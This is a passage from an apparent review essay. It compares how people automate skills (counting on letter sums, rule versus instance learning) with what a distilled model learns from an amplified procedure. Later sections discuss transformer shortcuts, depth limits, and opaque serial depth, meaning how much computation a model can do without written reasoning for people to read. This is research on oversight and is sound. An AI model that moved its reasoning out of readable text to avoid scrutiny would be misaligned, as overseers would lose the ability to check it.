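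The same division may explain Logan and Klapp's results in session 13. In *Individual Differences in the Evolution of Counting*, Dewi and Thevenot (2022) followed 12 training sessions with three sessions on new problems. Non-breakers benefited from their earlier practice in the first of these sessions, as expected if they had become better at counting. Breakers showed a benefit only after two sessions, and some of it may have come from practising the new problems. If most of Logan and Klapp's eight participants were breakers, the two studies agree.

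### The same steps, run faster

Non-breakers appear to have learned something that neither stored answers nor merged rules describe. Response time in a counting task is roughly

RT = a + s × t

where s is the number of steps, t is the time per step and a is the time for everything else, such as reading the equation and pressing a key. For a beginner, s equals the addend. An adult who remembers the answer replaces all the steps with a single retrieval, so the addend stops mattering. An adult who merges rules takes fewer steps, or no longer has to look up a fact at each one. The third possibility is that s stays equal to the addend and only t gets smaller. This adult still goes through D, E, F and G to check C + 4 = G, but does it faster. The nearest thing in Anderson's theory is the strengthening of rules with use.

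Thevenot, Pierre Barrouillet and their colleagues believe that adults solve very small additions such as 3 + 2 in this way. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman had found that six-year-olds took about 400 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, while adults took only 20 milliseconds longer. They considered 20 milliseconds too short for a counting step and suggested that adults remember the answer on 95% of trials and count on the other 5%, since 5% of 400 is 20.

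Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, attribute such small slopes to a rapid, unconscious scan along a mental number line or the series of number words. Once a person intends to add and has taken in both numbers, the scan finishes automatically. It works only for numbers from 1 to 4, because both numbers have to fit within a single focus of attention, which holds about four items. Experiments that show the operation sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers offer some indirect support. An early plus sign speeds up addition, as if it started a procedure, but an early multiplication sign doesn't speed up multiplication.

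After 25 sessions of practice, the students' letter sums still had a slope of 217 milliseconds per step, compared with estimates of around 45 for very small additions. Thevenot and colleagues accept that their participants' counting had not become automatic, and suppose that this would take years. The training experiments are therefore evidence that counting can persist and probably speed up, but they don't show whether it ever becomes unconscious. That question has to be studied in ordinary arithmetic, where nobody can observe the first day of practice.

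### Chen and Campbell's objections

In 2018 Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell reviewed the evidence for rapid counting and saw no reason to abandon retrieval. Much of the dispute is about where the slope ends. A scan limited to numbers up to 4 should produce a slope for sums like 3 + 2 and 4 + 3, but not for sums like 6 + 2. A 2016 study of adults by Kim Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet had found this pattern. Chen and Campbell replied that sums that make 10 are unusually easy and flatten the slope among the larger problems. Without sums that make 9 or 10, the boundary at 4 looks much less distinct. They also suggested that the slope itself may arise because memories of other problems interfere more with larger answers, since more sums make 7, for example, than make 4.

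Thevenot and Barrouillet answered that the adults in the 2016 study had not solved sums that make 10 faster than sums that make 9, and that Chen and Campbell had no mechanism to justify leaving out the 9s. Interference should also slow people down as the answers increase from 7 to 10 in problems with a number above 4, but the slope for those problems was −5 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond without the sums that make 10.

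A later study partly supports both sides. In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023) tested 128 people, from eight-year-olds to adults. They left out ties such as 3 + 3 and, as Chen and Campbell had recommended, sums that make 10, but kept sums that include a 1. The boundary then disappeared from the response times. When adults spoke their answers, each extra unit in the total added 59 milliseconds if both numbers were 4 or less and 67 milliseconds if one was larger.

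The brain scans did show a boundary at 4. The researchers first identified regions where activity increased with the size of the sum in eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count. In older children and adults, activity there still increased reliably for sums of numbers up to 4, but not for the others. The results were clearest in the intraparietal sulcus, which is important for processing numbers. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues interpret this as the same counting procedure becoming automatic. This is reasonable, but an area that handles numbers in general could respond to larger sums for other reasons, and the overall difference between the two sets of problems only just reached statistical significance.

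Newer data from children favour retrieval. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, gave single-digit additions to 61 first- and sixth-graders. First-graders took longer over larger ties (sums such as 4 + 4), while sixth-graders did not, which suggests that the older children remembered the answers. For all other sums, both groups took longer as the numbers grew. Andras and Macizo argue that this contradicts rapid counting, which requires different processes for the smallest sums and slightly larger ones. Their argument is strongest against the supposed boundary at 4. The fact that 12-year-olds still took longer over larger sums could by itself reflect either faster counting or memories that interfere with each other. The study also compared different children at the two ages, so it could not track how any one child changed.

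### Counting and remembering in one model

The training data suggest that the same person may solve some sums by counting and others from memory. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (*Cognitive Science*, April 2026) simulates a learner who does both. Each solved problem strengthens the association between the sum and its answer, and each count speeds up later counting through the same part of the sequence. On every trial, the simulated learner uses whichever method it expects to be faster.

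This explains why people memorize sums with large addends first. Suppose that counting takes 1 second plus 0.4 seconds for each letter, and that retrieving a still weak memory takes 2.4 seconds. The learner will remember C + 5, which takes 3 seconds to count, and continue to count C + 2, which takes 1.8. Most retrieval models of ordinary arithmetic predict the opposite order, because small sums are more common and children make fewer mistakes on them. In a simulation of adults who had practised letter sums for three weeks, the model reproduced the order found in the adults. But Rickard's participants reported remembering the answer equally often whether the addend was 3, 5 or 7.

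A second simulation dealt with the choice of letters. Some adults had practised with neighbouring letters (A, B, C) and others with every second letter (A, C, E). Adding 4 to each of A, B, C and D takes 16 counting steps, but these consist of only seven different moves from one letter to the next. With A, C, E and G, the 16 steps involve ten different moves, so each gets less practice. Counting should then speed up less, and memory should take over more often. Both the adults and the model relied more on retrieval when the letters were spaced.

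A strict instance theory has difficulty explaining the effect of spacing, because if counting never improves, the number of times a person has moved from D to E should not matter. As with Taatgen and Lee's model of air traffic control, though, a good match to the data shows only that these mechanisms are sufficient to produce the results. Logan's race between memory and counting also predicts that memory will take over first on large addends.

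### What the slope can and cannot show

An average slope can be misleading in either direction. Consider a person who never gets any faster at counting and always needs 1 second plus half a second per letter, but who can sometimes remember the answer, in 1.2 seconds. Suppose this person counts on 60% of trials with addend 2, 50% with addend 3 and 40% with addend 4. The mean times are then

- addend 2: 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.68 seconds
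- addend 3: 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.85 seconds
- addend 4: 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 seconds

The slope is 120 milliseconds per letter, almost exactly the speed of silent recitation, although this person never counts that fast. So the slope of 125 milliseconds per letter in Logan and Klapp's data may come from fast counting, or from slow counting on some trials and memory on others. Thevenot and colleagues acknowledge that even non-breakers may have remembered some answers.

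As in Rickard's analysis, the spread of the times can reveal such a mixture. This person's standard deviation with addend 4 is nearly 0.9 seconds, while someone who counts quickly on every trial could have the same mean with much less variation. To tell the two apart, researchers need to look at all of one person's times for one addend. Ideally, they would also ask after each trial how the person found the answer, though such reports are not always reliable.

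A slope of zero is easier to interpret, provided it comes from one person and does not depend on a drop at the largest addend, because someone who counts through the letters one by one must take longer when there are more of them. But a zero slope does not favour Logan over Anderson, because ACT-R's most specific rules also give the answer in one step.

The slope on practised sums also cannot show whether faster counting would help with a new sum. An experimenter could test this by training people on C + 2, C + 3 and C + 5, then testing them on C + 4. Someone whose counting steps had become faster should take a little longer on C + 4 than on C + 3, and a little less time than on C + 5. Someone who had only stored answers would have to count slowly again, or remember that C + 5 makes H and go back one letter.

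## Practised rules and repeated examples: when people learn which

Whether people come to rely on a rule or on remembered answers depends partly on what they practise. In 1997, Anderson and colleagues studied both kinds of learning in one task. They varied how often they repeated the same problem and in which direction people had to solve it.

### Hidden rules about dates

The participants first memorized eight facts about eight sports. One fact was that people went skydiving on Saturday at 5 p.m. and again on Monday at 4 p.m. The participants then learned that each fact illustrated a rule. For skydiving, the second session always comes two days later in the week and one hour earlier in the day than the first. From then on, a computer showed one session and the participants had to give the other. If the first session was on Friday at 3 p.m., the second was on Sunday at 2 p.m. On other problems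 they had to work backwards from the second session to the first.

People can solve these problems in four ways:

| Method | How it gives Sunday at 2 | Works for new dates? | Works in the unpractised direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Recall the memorized fact, work out how its two sessions differ, and apply the difference to Friday at 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Stated rule | Recall "two days later, one hour earlier" and apply it to Friday at 3 | Yes | Yes |
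| Production rule | Apply a rule for skydiving without first recalling the fact or the statement | Yes | No |
| Stored example | Recall that the answer for Friday at 3 was Sunday at 2 | No | Yes |

Production rules run only from IF to THEN, while a remembered pair of sessions can be used in either direction. Better performance in the practised direction (a directional asymmetry) is therefore a sign of production rules. If people do better on repeated dates, that is a sign of stored examples. Analogy and stated rules produce neither effect. The asymmetry is the strongest evidence for production rules when the dates do not repeat, because people might also recall a familiar example more easily in the direction they have practised.

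### What five days of practice changed

In Experiment 1, 28 students practised eight rules in one direction, 16 times a day each, for four days. Each day, two more of the rules also began to appear in reverse. By the fourth day, students were 0.39 seconds faster in the practised direction on rules first reversed in the last two days, and their error rate was 2.8 percentage points lower. They showed no such advantage on rules they had used both ways for longer. One problem a day for each rule used the sessions from the memorized fact, and students solved these problems faster than the others, presumably because they could recall the answer.

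About half the participants also reported after each problem whether they had used the original example or a rule. In most of these reports they said they had used a rule, even on the first day, before any asymmetry had appeared. Anderson and colleagues concluded that people first stated the rule to themselves in a form that works equally well in both directions. They put little trust in the reports, however, because one participant claimed to use the example every time and another claimed never to use it.

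Experiment 2 doubled the daily practice and added a fifth day. For each rule, a quarter of the problems used the same date, and the other dates did not repeat within a day. The asymmetry appeared after about 64 uses of a rule. On the last day it averaged 0.60 seconds for recently reversed rules and 0.04 seconds for rules reversed earlier. Repeating dates helped less than expected. On rules that had just been reversed, the 22 students took 7.74 seconds for repeated dates and 8.01 seconds for the others, with error rates of 4.1% and 5.1%. Both differences were statistically significant.

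On the last day, people took 6.14 seconds for repeated dates in the practised direction and 6.51 in reverse. For the other dates, they took 6.67 and 6.93 seconds. The asymmetry should have disappeared for repeated dates if people had simply recalled the answers, so they were apparently still using rules on many problems whose answers they had already given dozens of times.

By the end, the students could not recall 37.2% of the original facts, yet their error rate on the problems was only 3.0%. Experiment 3 gave nearly the same figures, 36.7% and 3.3%. Students who had forgotten the skydiving fact could not have been solving skydiving problems by analogy with it. But they could have been using another skydiving problem they remembered, so forgetting alone does not prove that they had a rule.

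### A final test on new dates

Experiment 3 divided 45 people into three equal groups. The first group practised each rule repeatedly on just two dates. The second never saw a date repeat within a day. For the third, half the problems used one repeated date. After five days, everyone solved problems with non-repeating dates in both directions.

| Practice | Time in the final test | Errors in the final test | Original facts forgotten |
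|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dates only | 11.19 s | 10.1% | 44.8% |
| Non-repeating dates only | 9.58 s | 4.0% | 30.6% |
| Half and half | 9.00 s | 4.5% | 34.8% |

On the final test, the group trained only on repeated dates was significantly slower than the other two groups combined. The overall difference in time among the three groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and no difference in errors was reliable, because people's error rates varied widely. These results are fairly good evidence that repetition left people slower on new dates, but only weak evidence that it made them less accurate. The groups also did not differ reliably in how much they forgot.

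The half-and-half group shows how stored answers can interfere with a rule. During practice, its members solved repeated dates faster than people who saw only repeated dates (7.61 seconds against 9.19, in the practised direction). But their error rate on non-repeating dates was 7.7%, compared with 3.3% for people who saw only such dates. They sometimes gave the repeated date's hour, as if they had answered from memory without checking that it was the same problem. In the final test, where no date was especially likely, they did about as well as the group that had practised only on non-repeating dates. They had evidently learned the rules too, but did not always use them when a familiar answer was available.

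Even the non-repeating dates were partly familiar. A sport's rule involves only seven pairs of days, so someone who remembers that a Friday skydiving session goes with a Sunday one can use that pair at any hour. Remembering parts of answers might explain some of the improvement on these dates, but it does not explain the asymmetry, because a remembered pair of days works in both directions.

The asymmetry averaged only about a quarter of a second. In *The Roles of Modeling, Microanalysis and Response Strategy in a Skill Acquisition Task*, Fincham and Anderson (1999) examined 47 people's individual mouse clicks to find the reason. Participants had to enter both the session shown on the screen and the answer. Sixteen always copied the given session first. They were about 470 milliseconds faster in the practised direction, and nearly all of that difference came at the third click, when they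 had to work out the new day. Eight others, who had ended up filling in the boxes from left to right, showed no asymmetry.

Fincham and Anderson suggested that most of these eight people had changed the order in which they responded during training, and so had never practised consistently enough to form production rules. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on very few people. The timing of the delay is better evidence, because people need a rule about skydiving to work out the new day but not to copy a date.

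Anderson and colleagues concluded that people use all four methods, in stages that overlap, so a person may use several on the same day. People begin with analogy and soon state the rule to themselves. Production rules emerge after about 50 uses, and stored answers take over for dates that recur often enough. Anderson and colleagues equated using rules, stated or compiled, with Logan's initial algorithm, and recalling stored answers with what he thought replaced it. But the algorithm itself also got faster, which Logan's model left out.

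### Twelve sums or seventy-two

*Modeling Speed-up and Transfer of Declarative and Procedural Knowledge* (Johnson, Wang and Zhang, 1998) describes a similar pattern that Mitchell Rabinowitz and Goldberg had already found with letter sums in 1995. Everyone solved 432 problems such as A + 2 = ?. One group practised 12 sums 36 times each, and the other practised 72 sums six times each. By the end, the 12-sum group answered in 1.29 seconds and the 72-sum group in 2.46. When both groups were given 12 new sums, the 12-sum group slowed to 2.86 seconds, while the 72-sum group took 2.43, no longer than before. The training that produced slower answers by the end of practice therefore prepared people better for new sums.

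These results could mean that the people who had practised 12 sums remembered them as facts, or that they had acquired production rules for those sums. To find out which, Rabinowitz and Goldberg ran a second experiment, testing subtractions that reversed sums both groups had practised, such as C − 2 = ?. People who had practised 12 sums took 4.56 seconds, and people who had practised 72 took 7.69. A rule that gives C for A + 2 would not have helped with C − 2, so at least some of the 12-sum group must have remembered the sums as facts.

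Even so, 4.56 seconds is a long time for recalling a fact and reversing it. Johnson and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 42 students and asked them how they solved the subtractions. Of the 20 who had practised 12 sums, 12 said they relied entirely on recalling and reversing an addition, and three said they only counted backwards. Only one of the 22 who had practised 72 sums reported reversing remembered sums. The average for the 12-sum group probably combines quick recall by some people with slow counting by others.

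People do not always notice that they can use a fact in reverse. In *Skill Acquisition and the Problems of Transfer*, Laitusis and Rabinowitz (1997) mixed the 12 reversed sums with 24 unrelated subtractions, and the benefit of practising the additions nearly vanished. The benefit returned when the reversed sums appeared on their own. Telling people that some of the problems were reversals made them more accurate on those problems but no faster. Poor performance on reversed problems is therefore weak evidence that someone has a rule rather than a stored fact.

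Rabinowitz and Goldberg thought their results counted against ACT-R, in which a remembered fact has no effect until a production rule retrieves it. They proposed that facts can come to mind and guide behaviour on their own. But ACT-R can produce the same pattern. In *Alphabet Arithmetic and ACT-R*, Trafton built a model in which practice on a few sums strengthens memories of the answers, while practice on many strengthens the links between neighbouring letters. Johnson and colleagues' model closely matched the results for new sums and correctly predicted which group would do better on reversed ones. But it was far too fast on the reversed sums, predicting less than half the time the 12-sum group took.

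### When the rule is hard to find

Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, argued that people can learn both rules and examples, and that whichever improves performance most will dominate. Stored examples should dominate when the rule is obscure and there are few enough cases to remember, and rules should dominate when they are easy to see and the cases are numerous.

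Their example of an obscure rule is Sugar Factory, a simulation that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced in 1984. The player decides each time how many workers to hire and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons of sugar. The program calculates production as

sₜ = 2wₜ − sₜ₋₁ + e

Here sₜ is the new production in thousands of tons, wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, and sₜ₋₁ is the previous production. The random term e is −1, 0 or 1. Both s and w range from 1 to 12, and the program replaces any result outside that range with the nearest limit. Players never see the equation.

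Suppose that production is at 3,000 tons, the player hires 600 workers and e is 0. Production rises to 12 − 3 = 9, or exactly 9,000 tons. If the player sensibly hires 600 workers again, production falls to 12 − 9 = 3, or 3,000 tons. The same decision alternately succeeds and fails, and the random term makes the pattern even harder to see.

A memory of the successful decision is still useful. The next time production is at 3,000 tons, 600 workers will again bring it to about 9,000. At 4,000 tons, they will bring it to about 8,000, so even remembering a similar situation gives a reasonable answer. Similar examples help much less in the date task, where recalling the answer for Friday gives the wrong day for Saturday.

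Taatgen and Wallach tested 40 students. Half ran the factory for 40 trials, and each of the others watched a replay of one of those runs. Everyone then ran it for 40 trials. The students who had practised hit the target 10.2 times on average, and those who had watched hit it 9.5 times. Random choices would have hit it about five times. Afterwards, the students saw pairs of production figures and had to say how many workers had produced the change. They answered correctly about 31% of the time for changes they had already seen and about 21% for new ones.

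An ACT-R model that started with each person's record of the first 40 trials, and learned only by storing further examples, controlled the factory about as well as the students. It also did better on familiar questions than on new ones. This shows that stored examples are enough to explain the students' limited success. The students missed the target on about three-quarters of the trials. Longer practice might have led some of them to the rule. Taatgen and Wallach acknowledged that the factory simulation's designers had built it to defeat attempts to find a rule.

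For the date task, they compared how long each method takes with what a person must learn first. Analogy is the slowest but requires only the memorized fact. A stated rule is faster, and a production rule slightly faster still, though it has to be learned separately for each direction. Recalling the answer is fastest, but a person needs seven to nine stored examples to cover the days for one sport, and about as many for the hours. In their ACT-R model, all four methods competed. At the start of each day, the model relied less on stored examples and more on rules, because many examples had faded overnight, while the rules were fewer and so had each received more practice.

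This explains why the asymmetry appears late and is usually small. Someone who has stated the rule can already apply it in both directions, and a production rule saves only the time needed to recall the statement. But the model may make the asymmetry too small. In a 1994 experiment by Anderson and Fincham, people practised rules in one direction for three days. They then took 8.9 seconds in that direction, 10.9 in reverse and 13 on rules they had not practised. The model's times were 8.4, 9.3 and 16 seconds, which are in the right order but show less than half the asymmetry. With the same settings, the model correctly predicted that the asymmetry in the 1997 Experiment 3 would shrink on the fifth day, as stored answers took over.

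Sugar Factory and the date task differ in so many ways that comparing them is a weak test of the argument. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the rule the same and change only the number of items, such as the comparison of 12 sums with 72. Even then, the task does not fully determine what people learn. Among people who practised identical letter sums for 25 sessions, some memorized many of the answers and others kept counting. Taatgen and Wallach expected such differences, because putting a rule into words takes extra effort that does not help with the current problem, and some people make that effort sooner than others.

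### A direct route from seeing to responding

*A Neurocomputational Theory of how Rule-Guided Behaviors Become Automatic* (Kovacs, Hélie and colleagues, 2020) explains automaticity by a change in which parts of the brain control a response. Suppose a person has to press A when the stripes on a disc are close to horizontal and B when they are steep. At first, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for working memory and deliberate control, apply the rule. They activate neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps select and prepare movements. Visual areas also connect directly to the premotor cortex, but these connections are still too weak to produce the right response.

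Each correct response strengthens the direct connections because the neurons at both ends are active together. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. Eventually the direct route can select the response without the prefrontal cortex, and it is faster because the signal crosses fewer connections. In the researchers' simulation, this change took about 8,000 trials.

Some of the evidence comes from monkeys that Jonathan Wallis and Earl Miller trained for months to apply the rules "same" and "different" to pairs of pictures. Neurons that responded to a particular rule became active after a median of 270 milliseconds in the premotor cortex and 330 in the prefrontal cortex, so the prefrontal activity cannot have caused the earlier premotor activity. However, Wallis and Miller did not record neurons at the start of training, so the idea that the order reversed during training is an inference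 from other research on how animals and people first learn rules.

Helie, Waldschmidt and Ashby (2010), in *Automaticity in rule-based and information-integration categorization*, gave people more than 10,000 trials of practice at sorting stimuli into categories. Kovacs and colleagues draw on two of the results. A second task that occupies working memory makes beginners less accurate at applying a rule. After this much practice, it still slowed people down but no longer made them less accurate. Swapping the two response buttons has little effect on beginners, but it made practised people less accurate, and they had not fully recovered after 600 trials. According to the neural account, practice had also strengthened the connections between the premotor neurons and the particular finger movements.

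A 2016 experiment by Jessica Roeder and Gregory Ashby tested whether people had stored a response to each stimulus. Over more than 12,000 trials, participants mostly practised one way of sorting the stimuli, but in every third session they used another, which required the opposite response to half the stimuli. If they had stored individual responses, the conflict should have made those stimuli harder. It did when no simple rule could describe the categories, but when a simple rule was available, it made no difference to speed or accuracy. Logan could reply that each instance includes the person's goal, so memories from one way of sorting need not come to mind during the other. But he would then have to explain why this prevented interference only when people had a rule.

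The automatic behaviour was still narrower than the verbal rule. In *On what it means to automatize a rule*, Kovacs and Ashby (2022) had 29 people sort striped discs by the angle of the stripes for 8,400 trials, then tested them on discs with new angles or new stripe widths. The same rule worked perfectly for both. On the neural account, new angles should activate visual neurons whose direct connections have not been trained, so people would have to apply the rule deliberately again. New widths should make no difference if only information about the angle reaches the premotor cortex. From this experiment and another, Kovacs and Ashby concluded that practice had linked a range of similar angles to a movement rather than making an abstract rule automatic.

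This differs from instance theory because the brain stores no separate record of each encounter. People respond faster to a familiar disc only because its connections are stronger. Kovacs and colleagues still see a likeness to Logan's theory, because in both accounts control passes from one process to another. In Anderson's theory, practice merges old rules into a faster one, whereas here it builds a separate route beside the old rule. A compiled rule for "steep" would also cover steep angles a person had never practised, but the direct route does not. People can still be accurate on those angles, but they have to pay attention again.

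The researchers have tested the account mainly on simple judgments like these, and it does not yet cover procedures with several steps, such as counting. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that repeatedly counting out 3 + 2 would gradually strengthen a direct link from that pair of numbers to 5, probably in the intraparietal sulcus. Such a link would apply to only one sum, much like one of Logan's remembered answers.

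## What it would mean for a distilled model to learn the procedure

In the neural account by Kovacs and colleagues, practice builds a fast route from stimulus to response while the old rule stays in place. Distillation also builds a fast route, but in a separate network that never carries out the amplified procedure. Whether this network has "learned the procedure" depends on what that means.

### Three senses of learning a procedure

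Call the amplified procedure P and the distilled model M. M can match P in three senses:

- Same training answers: M(x) = P(x) for every question x in the training data.
- Same function: M(x) = P(x) for every question in some wider range, such as all three-digit sums or all sums.
- Same steps: M also computes P's intermediate results and uses them to reach the answer.

A distilled model that follows the same steps as its teacher computes the same function, and so gives the same answers to the training questions. But it can give those answers without computing the same function, because many functions agree on any limited set of questions. Even if it does compute the same function, it may follow different steps, because many methods can compute it.

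Distilled models often fail to match even the answers of the larger models they imitate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that their predictions can be very different even when they have the capacity to match the larger model perfectly. A distilled model that imitates less closely can even be more accurate on new inputs. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely a distilled model's reasoning resembled the larger model's and how well it performed. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a distilled model has learned the larger model's method.

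### Adding three-digit numbers

Suppose an amplified system adds numbers the way children learn to at school. To add 467 and 538, H asks the model about one column at a time, starting on the right:

- 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
- 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.

The last carry becomes the leading digit, and H answers 1,005.

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs to add. The developers pick 1% of these at random, or 8,100 pairs, and train a new model on the pairs and their sums.

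The distilled model could become a lookup table that stores each training pair with its sum. The table would give the correct sum for the 1% of pairs it contains and no answer for the other 801,900.

A distilled model that has stored examples of addition could answer a new problem with the sum of the closest stored pair. If it has stored 346 + 512 = 858, it may also answer 858 for 347 + 512, though the correct sum is 859. It would be off by less than ten on most new pairs, but exactly right on only about 5% of them, when the differences between the new pair and the stored one cancel out, as they do if it uses 346 + 512 to answer 347 + 511.

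The model could instead learn the digit facts and the carry step. There are 200 facts, because each of the 100 pairs of digits can come with or without a carry. The training data are ample, since each fact appears about 40 times in the tens column alone. A model that learns both will add all 810,000 pairs of numbers correctly.

So is a learner that has separate facts for the units, tens and hundreds columns. Only longer numbers reveal the difference:

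| Learner | 8,100 training pairs | Other three-digit pairs | Four-digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | All right | No answers | No answers |
| Similarity to stored pairs | All right | About 5% right | None right |
| Separate facts for each column | All right | All right | None right |
| 200 shared facts and the carry step | All right | All right | All right |

The similarity learner cannot correctly add any two four-digit numbers, because the smallest such sum is 2,000 and the largest sum it can have stored is 1,998. The learner with separate facts for each column has none for the thousands column, so it fails too. The learner that shares facts across columns succeeds if it can repeat the carry step a fourth time.

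A model in any row of the table could score perfectly on the training items, so, as with practised adults and new letter sums, the test has to use new items. Testing the model on new three-digit pairs would show if it was a lookup table or a similarity learner, but would not distinguish between the last two rows.

A real network need not resemble any of these learners. One that averaged nearby sums could do far better than 5%, because sums increase evenly. For example, it could correctly answer 859 for 347 + 512 by averaging 346 + 512 = 858 and 348 + 512 = 860. Such a network could be right very often without computing a carry.

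### Exact shortcuts

An exact shortcut gives the same answers as the procedure on every input, but by fewer or different steps. Carrying in addition has a simple one. Two digits that add up to 9 pass on whatever carry reaches them, so the carry into any column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. The carry is 1 if those digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 if they add up to 8 or less or if there is no such column.

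In 467 + 538, the shortcut finds the carry into the leading position by skipping 4 + 5 and 6 + 3, which each sum to 9 and only pass a carry along, and stopping at 7 + 8, which produces a carry of 1. It can do this for every column at the same time, so a 64-digit sum needs no more rounds than a three-digit one. The school method needs 64 steps in a row for a 64-digit sum.

This kind of parallel work suits a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and in each layer every position in the text can draw on many others at once. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers can replace the work of a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its state after symbol t is

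qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where σₜ is the symbol and δ is a fixed rule. In column addition, the state is the carry and the symbol is a pair of digits.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer combines the effects of neighbouring symbols before computing the state. When adding numbers, for instance, two adjacent columns together produce a carry, stop one or pass one on. Pairs then combine into fours and fours into eights, so six rounds cover 64 columns. For many automata, including the one for carrying, a constant number of layers is enough for any length.

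An almost exact shortcut can be very hard to detect. Suppose a network looks back at most three columns for a carry, and assumes there is none if the digits in each of those columns add up to 9. It adds all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers correctly. On four-digit pairs it is wrong once in 2,250 times. For example, it drops the leading 1 from 4,567 + 5,438 = 10,005 and answers 5. A test of a hundred random four-digit sums would probably miss the fault. On 64-digit numbers it would be wrong nearly 3% of the time.

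Liu and colleagues found similar faults in trained networks. On sequences like those in training, their best networks were more than 99% accurate at tasks such as telling whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Accuracy fell when a sequence had an unusual number of 1s or was longer than those in training. The networks probably counted the 1s and then relied on having learned which counts were even.

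For addition, an exact shortcut is as good as the school method and faster. A shortcut is more worrying when people trust a procedure because of its steps, as with the personal assistant's budget check.

### How much fits into one pass

A transformer uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, which limits how much it can do in sequence before it answers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if a transformer stores each number with about log n bits, where n is the length of the input, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. Each gate can test whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on.

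Addition is in TC⁰, but solving systems of linear equations exactly and deciding whether any given grammar can generate a given sentence probably are not. If they are not, no amount of training will let a fixed-depth transformer do either in one pass for inputs of every size. This remains uncertain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still lists the question as open.

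The limit also does not apply to short inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that 32 layers are enough to run finite automata on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on inputs of up to about 440,000. A network would need suitable weights to do this, and training may not find them.

In iterated amplification, the procedure can get longer every round while the network keeps the same number of layers. If H asks two questions in a row each time, after 20 rounds one answer stands for about a million successive calls to the original model. Each round of distillation replaces only two calls with one, which makes the total compression easy to overlook. The network may keep up if the work has a shortcut, as addition does. Otherwise, the procedure eventually becomes too long, and the distilled model can only answer easier questions correctly or give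 approximate answers.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential work a model can do without showing it. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable output and the next. The upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models are between 4,490 and 11,662. One step of a procedure can take many of these operations. Even adding up a thousand numbers takes ten in a row. The measure excludes enormous circuits, because a big enough lookup table can compute anything in very few steps. Such a table would need about 10¹²⁸ entries for 64-digit addition.

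In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found no open model with a depth above 17,000 among those that reason in written text. Training a model to fold several written steps into one pass does not increase its depth, because it still has the same layers. Depth would increase in a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly, or in a model with latent reasoning, which feeds its internal state back in without turning it into words. Either design could absorb much longer procedures, but people would have less written reasoning to read.

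Training on questions that are too hard for the network may also worsen the method it uses on easier ones. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained networks to tell which points in a diagram are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links, or nine links for two layers. When much of the training data contained longer paths, networks learned to guess from the number of links at each point.

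A two-layer network trained on random diagrams was almost perfect on new random ones, but it failed on nearly all diagrams made of two separate chains of ten points, although no path in them had more than nine links. When Ye and colleagues kept the training data within the limit, networks learned the proper algorithm. If this holds for other tasks, developers should be careful about distilling answers from procedures too long for the network to reproduce.

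### The missing fallback

In one important respect, an adult who has memorized letter sums is like the lookup table, and an adult who has compiled a general rule is like the learner with the 200 facts. We cannot tell the two adults apart by testing them only on items they have practised.

The comparison fails when the fast method gives no answer. An adult who cannot remember R + 5 can still count forward from R, as Logan and Klapp's participants did when they were given new letters. A network trained only on answers has never added column by column. If all it has learned is a set of stored sums, it has no slower method for sums outside that set.

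The model will still answer an unfamiliar sum just as quickly, because a single pass goes through the same layers for every question. The user therefore sees no delay that might suggest something is wrong. Psychologists got much of their evidence about counting from response times, but here response times can't show whether the model has learned the procedure.

People do not always use their fallback when they should. In Anderson and colleagues' date experiment, people sometimes gave a familiar answer instead of applying a rule they had learned.

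Some distilled models do have a fallback. A language model that learned column addition from textbooks before distillation may still be able to write out the steps on request. Developers can also keep the amplified procedure and send difficult questions to it, but then a person or part of the system has to recognize which questions are difficult. Logan's race involves no such decision, because the counting is already under way.

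The two kinds of learning also have different starting points. In Anderson's theory, a person starts with a working procedure and shortens it by merging its steps, whereas training on answers starts without a procedure and adjusts the network until its outputs match the answers. The network can therefore settle on any method that produces those answers. People often keep a version of the old method, but that is little reason to expect the same of a network.

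### Training on the intermediate steps

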